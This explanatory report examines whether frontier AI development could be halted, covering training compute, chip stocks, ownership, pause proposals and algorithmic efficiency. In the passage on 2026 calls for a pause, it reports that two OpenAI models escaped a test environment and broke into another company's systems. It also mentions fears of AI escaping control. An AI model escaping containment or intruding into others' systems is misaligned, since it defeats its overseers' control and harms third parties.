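# Could AI development be halted? Network shutdowns, limits on processing power and other measures

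## What building an AI system requires, and what a halt could mean

A halt to AI development would mean deliberately stopping the creation of AI systems more capable than existing ones, whether by law, treaty, agreement among companies or force. A slowdown would only delay such systems. Prominent calls for a halt or a slowdown began in 2023 and have since come from researchers, campaigners and the heads of some of the largest AI companies. How feasible either would be depends largely on what physical resources a developer needs to build such a system, in what quantities, and who controls the supply.

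### What goes into a frontier model

Most of the debate concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These programs produce text and computer code, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The core of such a model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by a computation called training. The training program has the model guess the next word or word fragment in a passage of text, compares the guess with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better guess more likely. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then refine the model in a further stage called post-training, for instance by having it attempt mathematics problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large team of researchers, found that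 gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A frontier model is one whose general ability is at or near the highest yet reached.

The work runs on specialised chips, still called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from video-game hardware. One common type, Nvidia's H100, costs around $30,000, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book in favour of a halt, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A developer needs many of these chips, connected by very fast links in a cluster, because they divide the work and constantly exchange results. Few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, each the size of a school bus and weighing 200 tons.

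The chips also need a lot of electricity. According to the companion page, each one draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city, along with transmission lines that are hard to hide. Generating the power on site would also leave traces, since 10,000 chips on diesel generators would burn roughly one tank truck of fuel a day.

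Data, methods and staff are less tangible. The data consist of text, code, images and, increasingly, problems with answers that a program can check. Copying them costs almost nothing. Methods are the techniques used for training. Many developers use one called mixture-of-experts, which saves computation by activating only part of the model for each fragment of text. Once a method is published, nobody can withdraw it. People who can find new methods are scarcer. The companion page's estimate is perhaps hundreds or low thousands, with the caveat that a more conservative count could be far higher. AI systems have also begun to do some of the work. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published research arguing that its models already wrote the large majority of the code entering its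 codebase.

### Measuring a training run

Compute is the field's word for processing power. Its smallest unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that it consumes. Four numbers give that total:

chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds = total FLOP

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips actually reach, given that they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Suppose a developer has 100,000 of them, achieves a utilisation of 40% and trains for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

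100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Real runs have reached this range. The largest of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm blog's summary of that report. A single H100 would take about 27,000 years to complete the run in the example. At $30,000 each, the 100,000 chips needed for that run would alone cost $3 billion.

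By the same formula, a developer with 10,000 chips instead of 100,000 needs 1,000 days to reach the same total. A cap on cluster size therefore lengthens a training run, while a cap on total FLOP prohibits any run that exceeds it, however long the run takes. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three.

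### Why training is easier to restrict than inference

Inference means running a finished model to turn a request into an answer or an action. The weights stay fixed, and the process takes far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers favour a halt. The leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, are about one terabyte each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them could hold the weights, with a few more for working space.

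A government that wants to prevent a training run therefore has to find and watch large buildings that use a lot of power. To stop a finished model from running, it would have to find every copy and every small group of chips able to run one. Even a careful developer has many copies, because training spreads the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, because a developer could erase every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. He considers it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards.

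The contrast between training a model and running it is greatest when only a single copy runs. Serving millions of customers takes many chips in known places, and the authorities could close such a service about as easily as they could stop a training run. Developers can also get better answers from a model without retraining it, by letting it compute for longer on each one. Barnett notes that if dangerous abilities required a lot of this extra computation, only large clusters might be able to supply it, and a government that monitored training would already be watching those clusters. He adds that the sharp distinction between training and inference is a feature of current methods and could become less clear.

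### Four different aims

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the main goal of a halt as stopping the advance of AI capabilities worldwide. It distinguishes the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training, and treats limits on research separately. Public argument often fails to distinguish these measures, although a law that achieved one might not affect the others.

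A ban on training new models would leave today's chatbots in service. If the ban covered only large new training runs, developers could also keep improving their existing models through post-training, often with a fraction of the original compute.

Better methods of building AI lower the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed limit on training becomes less effective as they spread. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain progress for more than a few months. These restrictions would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but to monitor research they might have to track individual scientists and interview them regularly about their work. If AI systems came to do most of the research, rules for human scientists would achieve much less.

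Many people take "switching AI off" to mean stopping existing models from running. That would be the urgent task if a dangerous model already existed. On its own, though, it would leave the weights, chips and methods in place, so developers could resume whenever the restriction lapsed.

Barnett argues that a government that wants high assurance needs largely the same monitoring to slow AI development as to halt it. Rules that rely on legal liability or on companies' own reports would need less. A slowdown can succeed more easily than a halt, though, because it only has to last for a limited time. If developers find a way round a six-month delay in the seventh month, the delay has still succeeded, whereas a halt would have failed.

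### Calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

The question reached a wide public in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Business Insider counted 1,125 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000.

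The open letter asked for a pause only in training. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explained that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. It suggested a threshold on training compute, saying that most researchers considered total computation a good proxy for a system's power. The institute answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that.

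Yudkowsky (2023), who had worked on the subject since 2001, thought the letter asked for far too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* called for closing all large GPU clusters and ending all large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted a limit on training compute that would fall as methods improved, and he wanted every GPU sold to be tracked. He also held that states should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war over its enforcement. No leading developer adopted the six-month pause or the shutdown.

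By 2026 part of the pressure came from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that automating AI research might push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan reported that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

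In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) saw this restraint as the letter's strength, because people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Soares, whom he quotes, objected that the wording was too soft for a technology that some experts think could destroy civilisation. The signatures are good evidence of worry among senior staff but weaker evidence about the whole workforce, since a rough count that Mowshowitz reproduces put the signatories at about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

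More specific proposals followed in November, after several companies had paused or delayed some of their own work. Pachocki suggested common limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (2026). He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and therefore on what a model can do rather than the compute behind it. Amodei wanted the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). He also urged Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train successors for 60 to 90 days, which would slow research by limiting inference.

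People who want a halt, or at least the means for one, fear that AI systems with unintended goals could escape human control and that malicious users could use AI to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. They also fear that an arms race could lead to war, and that whoever held the strongest systems could gain unchecked power. Barnett and colleagues cite all of these risks and add that a very fast transition would leave the world little time to prepare. Opponents argue that a halt would delay or prevent medical and scientific advances, and that China might gain an advantage from an American pause. Some regard human-level AI as hype. Others object to the powers that enforcement would give governments, and Mowshowitz notes that many critics see any groundwork for a deal as the beginning of international tyranny.

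### Six questions for any measure

Proposals as different as a ban on data centres and a treaty on training runs become comparable through the same six questions.

1. Which input does the measure remove? Chips and electricity are bulky and visible, while data and published methods are already out of reach.

2. How much of the world's supply does it reach? A small remainder can matter. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 10,000 H100s outside the measure would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

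3. How soon does it take effect? An order to power down a data centre could stop work there the same day, whereas a ban on making new chips would leave every existing one in use. Some tools are also unready. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres, but they place chips that securely report their own location in a class of measures that lack even working prototypes.

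4. How long does it hold? Developers may find better methods, smuggle chips or move abroad. Some barriers are more durable: the companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book expects that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain for advanced chips.

5. What does it cost? The bill may include lost services and investment, delayed benefits, intrusive inspection and, for the harshest measures, a risk of armed conflict.

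6. Who must agree? Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described companies that see a possible need to slow down but cannot afford to do so alone. States have a similar problem with their rivals. Barnett thinks that an agreement could start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, likewise considers those two countries enough to begin with. In November 2026, however, President Trump still opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

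## How fast processing power for AI is growing

Any measure that restricts chips or data centres would apply to a stock of hardware that roughly tripled in 2025. The size, growth and ownership of that stock determine how much of the world's supply a measure could reach and how soon it would have an effect. The main public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, which publishes growth rates for several quantities that are easy to confuse.

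| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Electrical power of the largest single data centre | since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
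| Compute per training run, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |

### How many chips there are

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them. For Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60% of the total, Epoch combines its quarterly revenue from AI hardware with estimates of each chip type's price. Epoch checks the result against Nvidia's announcement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The estimates for Amazon's in-house chips are the least certain. Most estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch's guide to its sales database.

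The total is in H100-equivalents, which Epoch bases on each chip's rated top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format. This leaves out differences in how fast chips can move data. The choice of measure can greatly affect estimates of growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimated that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times in one year. Over the same year, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times on an index that also counts memory and the links between chips.

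By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Fewer were running, because a delivered chip still has to be installed in a server and a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at about 16 million if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six.

### Why sales double every seven months or every nine

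In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's computing capacity for AI had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The headline refers to total capacity, but the estimate is the trend in capacity sold each quarter. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a lower figure of 2.5 a year, also for quarterly sales, but that trend starts in 2024 and so leaves out an exceptional year.

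In 2023 sales grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch's table lists chips equivalent to about 91,000 H100s for the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 37.5, an average of a little over 3.3 times a year, so both estimates can be right. The lower one is the better guide to the next few years.

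The stock of chips can grow at a different rate from sales. In 2025 the stock tripled, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales for a while because it contains few older chips relative to new ones. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will settle into growing at that rate too.

Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The computing capacity of Google's chip shipments, however, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. An older Epoch series, which covers only Nvidia, shows total computing power growing by about 2.3 times a year since 2019. Compared with that longer-term rate, the-present pace looks ordinary and 2023 looks unusual.

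### The largest data centres and the largest training runs

Developers have mostly trained each model on chips located close together, so the size of the largest site matters as well as the world's total processing power. In August 2024 the largest was a Google data centre with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, it was Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000. The estimate that the largest site's capacity doubles every seven months rests on only a handful of data centres, so one late project could shift it noticeably.

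Construction plans suggest that growth will be uneven. Epoch AI's June 2026 schedule showed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. The next record would come only in October 2027, when a Google site would reach 2 million, followed by Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million by January 2028. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest.

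Training runs have grown faster than either the stock of chips or the largest site. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that training compute for notable AI models of all kinds has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. The largest run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, so there may well have been larger runs since.

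The leading developers could expand their computing power faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of its chips. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, so its share of the world's stock rose. A single training run still uses very little of that stock. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have done the calculations needed to train Grok 4 in about 22 hours. They could not have been used this way in practice, because they were spread across hundreds of sites and most were busy with other work. But the comparison shows that a restriction could miss only a small fraction of the world's hardware and still leave enough to train a frontier model.

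### More chips, faster chips, more money, more power

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The data centre that OpenAI's partners were building at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* uses these two systems to estimate that the raw speed of a frontier training cluster rose about 160-fold in four years, or about 3.55-fold a year. The number of chips grew roughly 19-fold and the speed of each chip about 8-fold, which is equivalent to doubling the number of chips and increasing the speed per chip by about 70% every year.

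Newer chips cost more each but less for the same computing power. Based on Epoch AI's listed prices, the computing power of one H100 costs about $38,000 with A100s, $25,000 with H100s and $15,000 with Blackwell B200s. Newer chips also use less electricity for that computing power, about 1,270 watts with A100s, 700 with H100s and 475 with B200s.

Spending has also grown quickly. Epoch estimates that capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has historically risen about 30% a year. At those rates, purchases of computing power would multiply by about 2.2 each year (1.7 × 1.3). The increase in 2025 was larger, and the unusually big fall in cost that came with Blackwell chips may explain much of the difference.

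Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier. Epoch expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world GDP.

Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing power, though still very fast. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Over those two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold, nearly twice as much as its power capacity. The records for single sites show the same pattern, with computing capacity doubling every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) and power every ten months (2.3-fold), so computing per watt rises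 by over 40% a year.

In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. That figure excludes cooling, networking and other equipment, which roughly double a data centre's demand, so the whole stock would have needed more than 20 gigawatts once installed.

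### Limits on supply

An AI chip needs three components: a processor cut from an advanced silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and packaging (a process called CoWoS) that joins the two closely enough to work at full speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* shows that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, while memory has taken a growing share of spending on AI chip components, which Epoch AI estimates rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

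Some of these components leave more room for growth than others. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A chip designer could in principle get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. High-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging have almost no other buyers to outbid, so further growth has to come from new production lines. A government that wanted to limit AI hardware could restrict those two components, which would affect few other products.

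A one-gigawatt data centre also needs matching generating capacity and a grid connection. The builders of the very largest sites have so far found both. The record for power capacity has kept doubling, and some of these projects went from empty land to operation in under two years. Smaller projects may wait longer for a connection. A study described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* examined the chips, power and data that present trends would require up to 2030, and concluded that the likely bottlenecks could be overcome. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the subject, commissioned the study.

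Financing may limit growth sooner. In June 2026 Epoch projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in that year's third quarter, after which they would need to borrow or draw on reserves. But a case study of Anthropic in August concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

Epoch argues that the leading developers' computing power will eventually grow more slowly because their share of the world's chips can't keep rising. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending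 every year from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

Even then, the stock of chips would keep growing. With constant spending, companies would still add new and better chips every year. The reported limits therefore suggest slower growth around the end of the decade rather than a halt. A government hoping for a natural halt would first have to wait through several more years of expansion.

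### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed itself. An order binding these five firms would reach most of the supply within a single jurisdiction, although some of their data centres are abroad. It would not cover the remaining 29%, which is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

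National shares depend on whether one counts by owner or by location. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure omits smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. A later estimate, based on customs records and listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, counts hardware by destination. By that count, about 72% has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

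Chinese facilities are hard to observe from outside. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also relied on Epoch's data, treated the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. But even 5% of the stock was about a million H100-equivalents, a hundred times the 10,000 that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under a year. China's small share puts it behind in a race for the largest models, but would not prevent it from building a model like the frontier models of 2025 if other countries stopped.

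The companies that build frontier models mostly do not own the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers. For the end of 2025, Epoch's central estimates of compute in use are 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1.0 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the world's working chips if 16 million were running and 51% if 12 million were. Epoch thinks the five probably used less than half. Some of these estimates have wide ranges because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between AI research and other business.

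The rest of the world's AI chips go to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and systems that select advertisements and social media posts or are used in robotics and biology. A general restriction on AI chips would therefore affect many firms that do no frontier development. Restricting only the five laboratories would leave at least half of the hardware available to others.

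AI laboratories use only part of their compute to train new models. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving customers and research. Final training runs probably took less than half of the research share, since Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A company that had to stop training could switch its training chips to inference in its existing data centres.

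The largest concentrations of chips are easy to find. By September 2026 Epoch, a small nonprofit with no power to demand information, had used satellite images, building permits and other public records to map 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors with access to sales records and electricity contracts could presumably find much more.

### What a stop on new chips would achieve

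When capacity grows by a factor of g each year, chips bought within the past year make up 1 − 1/g of the total, ignoring the few that have gone out of service. That is about 70% at 3.3 times a year and 60% at 2.5 times. The stock of chips in early 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, was tiny compared with today's. A stop on new chips is most effective early, because even at the lower rate each year of waiting leaves 2.5 times as much hardware in place.

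The following figures take today's stock as 100 and assume growth of 2.5 times a year without restrictions.

| Measure | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Permanent stop on new chips | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Annual sales frozen at the present level | 100 | 160 | 220 | 280 |
| One-year stop, chip factories do not expand | 100 | 100 | 250 | 625 |
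| One-year stop, chip factories keep expanding | 100 | 100 | 475 | 1,413 |

A permanent stop would hold computing power at the level it had reached when the stop began. After three years, that would be less than a tenth of what the world would otherwise have had. If the ban covered only sales, working capacity would rise at first. At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents were on their way into service, so working capacity could still have grown by 25% to 67% in the months after a sales ban on that date.

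How long a one-year stop in chip sales delays the growth of processing power depends on what the factories do during the stop. If the industry also suspends its expansion, every later level of capacity arrives exactly one year late. If it keeps building production lines, sales resume at the level they would have reached anyway, and the stock of processing power is less than four months behind schedule one year after the stop ends and little more than one month behind after two years. If manufacturers keep making chips and store them, the delay disappears as soon as they can deliver. To cause a lasting delay, a moratorium would have to cover factory expansion and stockpiles as well as sales.

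A fixed stock of chips would not immediately limit the size of training runs either. With the 760,000 H100-equivalents it had in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus could perform about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at the same speed and utilisation as before, five times the compute used to train Grok 4. In a full year it could perform nearly 10^28 FLOP, or 19 times Grok 4's compute. If the largest known run grew fivefold a year, it would take almost two years to reach that size. The actual margin is probably narrower, because developers may already have exceeded Grok 4 without saying so. However, they could also link several sites or take chips from other uses, and better algorithms would let them get more from the same hardware.

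### How long the existing chips would last

Without new supply, capacity would fall only as chips failed or their owners retired them. According to Epoch's guide to its sales data, AI hardware lasts several years, though the exact number is controversial, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are likely still in service. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because recent purchases far outweigh them.

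By a rough calculation, a production stop would reduce the stock of chips slowly. Suppose sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip works for exactly five years. About 85% of the capacity would remain three years after the stop, and about 60% after four, because most of the chips were nearly new when production ended. The last ones would fail at the end of the fifth year. If chips lasted only three years, about 90% of the capacity would remain after one year and 64% after two. Real chips would fail at varying ages, so the decline would start earlier and end later.

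Chips may also stay in use longer under a ban than they do during a period of rapid growth. In Epoch AI's series for Nvidia, a generation of chips tends to contribute less than half of the company's total computing power about four years after its introduction, mainly because so many newer chips have been added. An owner with limited electricity has good reason to replace A100s with B200s, which do the same work on less than 40% of the power. If no B200s were for sale, the owner would have good reason to keep the A100s running, repair them and take parts from broken machines. A government that wanted capacity to fall within months would have to shut down or remove chips already in use.

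## How fast the processing power needed is falling

Even if a government held the world's stock of AI chips constant, developers could build better models by using those chips more efficiently. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set a record for recognising objects in photographs. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a study which found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the training compute. Language models have improved in the same way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on a common test of general knowledge, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows.

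Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. How fast it improves largely determines how long a limit on training compute would remain effective.

### Where the savings come from

Some of the savings come from model design. Nearly all language models now use the Transformer, a 2017 design that processes the words of a passage in parallel, whereas the older LSTM design processed them one at a time.

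Better data have also helped. A typical public dataset of 2019 consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the makers of the best datasets started with copies of the whole web and used a trained program to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of newer data and newer model recipes separately. They took a published recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Data may matter less for frontier models, because large models have more capacity to spare for poor text than small ones. Many of the design changes also kept very large training runs from breaking down,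 a benefit that this test could not measure.

### Estimates of the rate

To estimate how fast the need for compute is falling, researchers compare the training compute and ability of models released at different times. The data are limited because developers often keep training compute secret and most tests become too easy within a year or two.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, long supplied the standard figure. Using models from 2012 to 2023, it estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, not post-training, and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has criticised the estimate, arguing that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The 95% confidence interval,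 recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way round the problem of tests that become too easy. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, which gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed a simple relationship between ability and compute:

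ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes in the same way, so differences in ability should come from compute alone. The average value of k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

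Small errors in k change this result greatly, and k is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 generation alone gives a fourfold fall each year, while Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. The full range is from 1, which would mean no saving, to 50.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI, Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI ability falls. He took several score levels on an index that averages ten tests. For each level, he plotted the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach it, and measured how steeply the line fell. The median reduction was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold because each line was based on only two to eight models. Scher's own guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

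He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it, with about a tenth of the processing power used in training. At that rate, the processing power needed would fall 40-fold in a year.

One reason for the higher figures is that catching up is easier than leading, because latecomers know that the goal is attainable and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude the saving from training on another model's outputs by leaving models trained this way out of their main estimate. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests. Many newer models compute for longer on each answer, and this extra processing offsets part of the apparent saving in training.

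A reader who raised some of these objections to Scher's post still thought threefold was too low for catching up, and made a forecast that implied a 13-fold fall over the following year. The best guess at Epoch AI is 10-fold for training as a whole, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Tenfold seems a reasonable central figure, though the evidence for it is weak.

### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, about 29,000 H100s would complete the run in 100 days. The table shows what the same ability would require if the compute needed kept falling at each of the estimated rates.

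| Fall per year | Estimate | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for a 100-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^24 | 290 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 | 110 |
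| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |

A law that banned runs above 10^25 FLOP would put this ability out of reach for about two years at the lowest rate and for seven months at the highest. To keep it there, the government would have to lower the limit every year by the same factor. Inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters, and a cluster of 800 chips is much easier to hide than one of 29,000.

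Barnett thinks that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. One H100 chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. For it to train a model as capable as Grok 4 in that time, the compute needed would have to fall about 145,000-fold from what xAI used. This would take about 11 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, between six and seven years at sixfold, and three years at 60-fold. It would take somewhat longer for a gaming card, which is slower than an H100. The three-year estimate is the least reliable because nobody has observed the 60-fold rate for that long.

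Better methods could also produce abilities that no model yet has. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of frontier models has risen by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods and data would add about 0.3 units a year even with no increase in compute. On these figures, freezing the size of training runs would roughly halve the pace of progress. But the estimate of 0.3 has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so a freeze could slow progress much more than that or hardly at all.

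### Whether methods would keep improving under a limit

All of these projections assume that methods would improve as quickly under a limit as they have without one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They varied the features of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed less than tenfold, or less than 100-fold after allowing for others they did not test. Yet the older estimate, that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, implies that it fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

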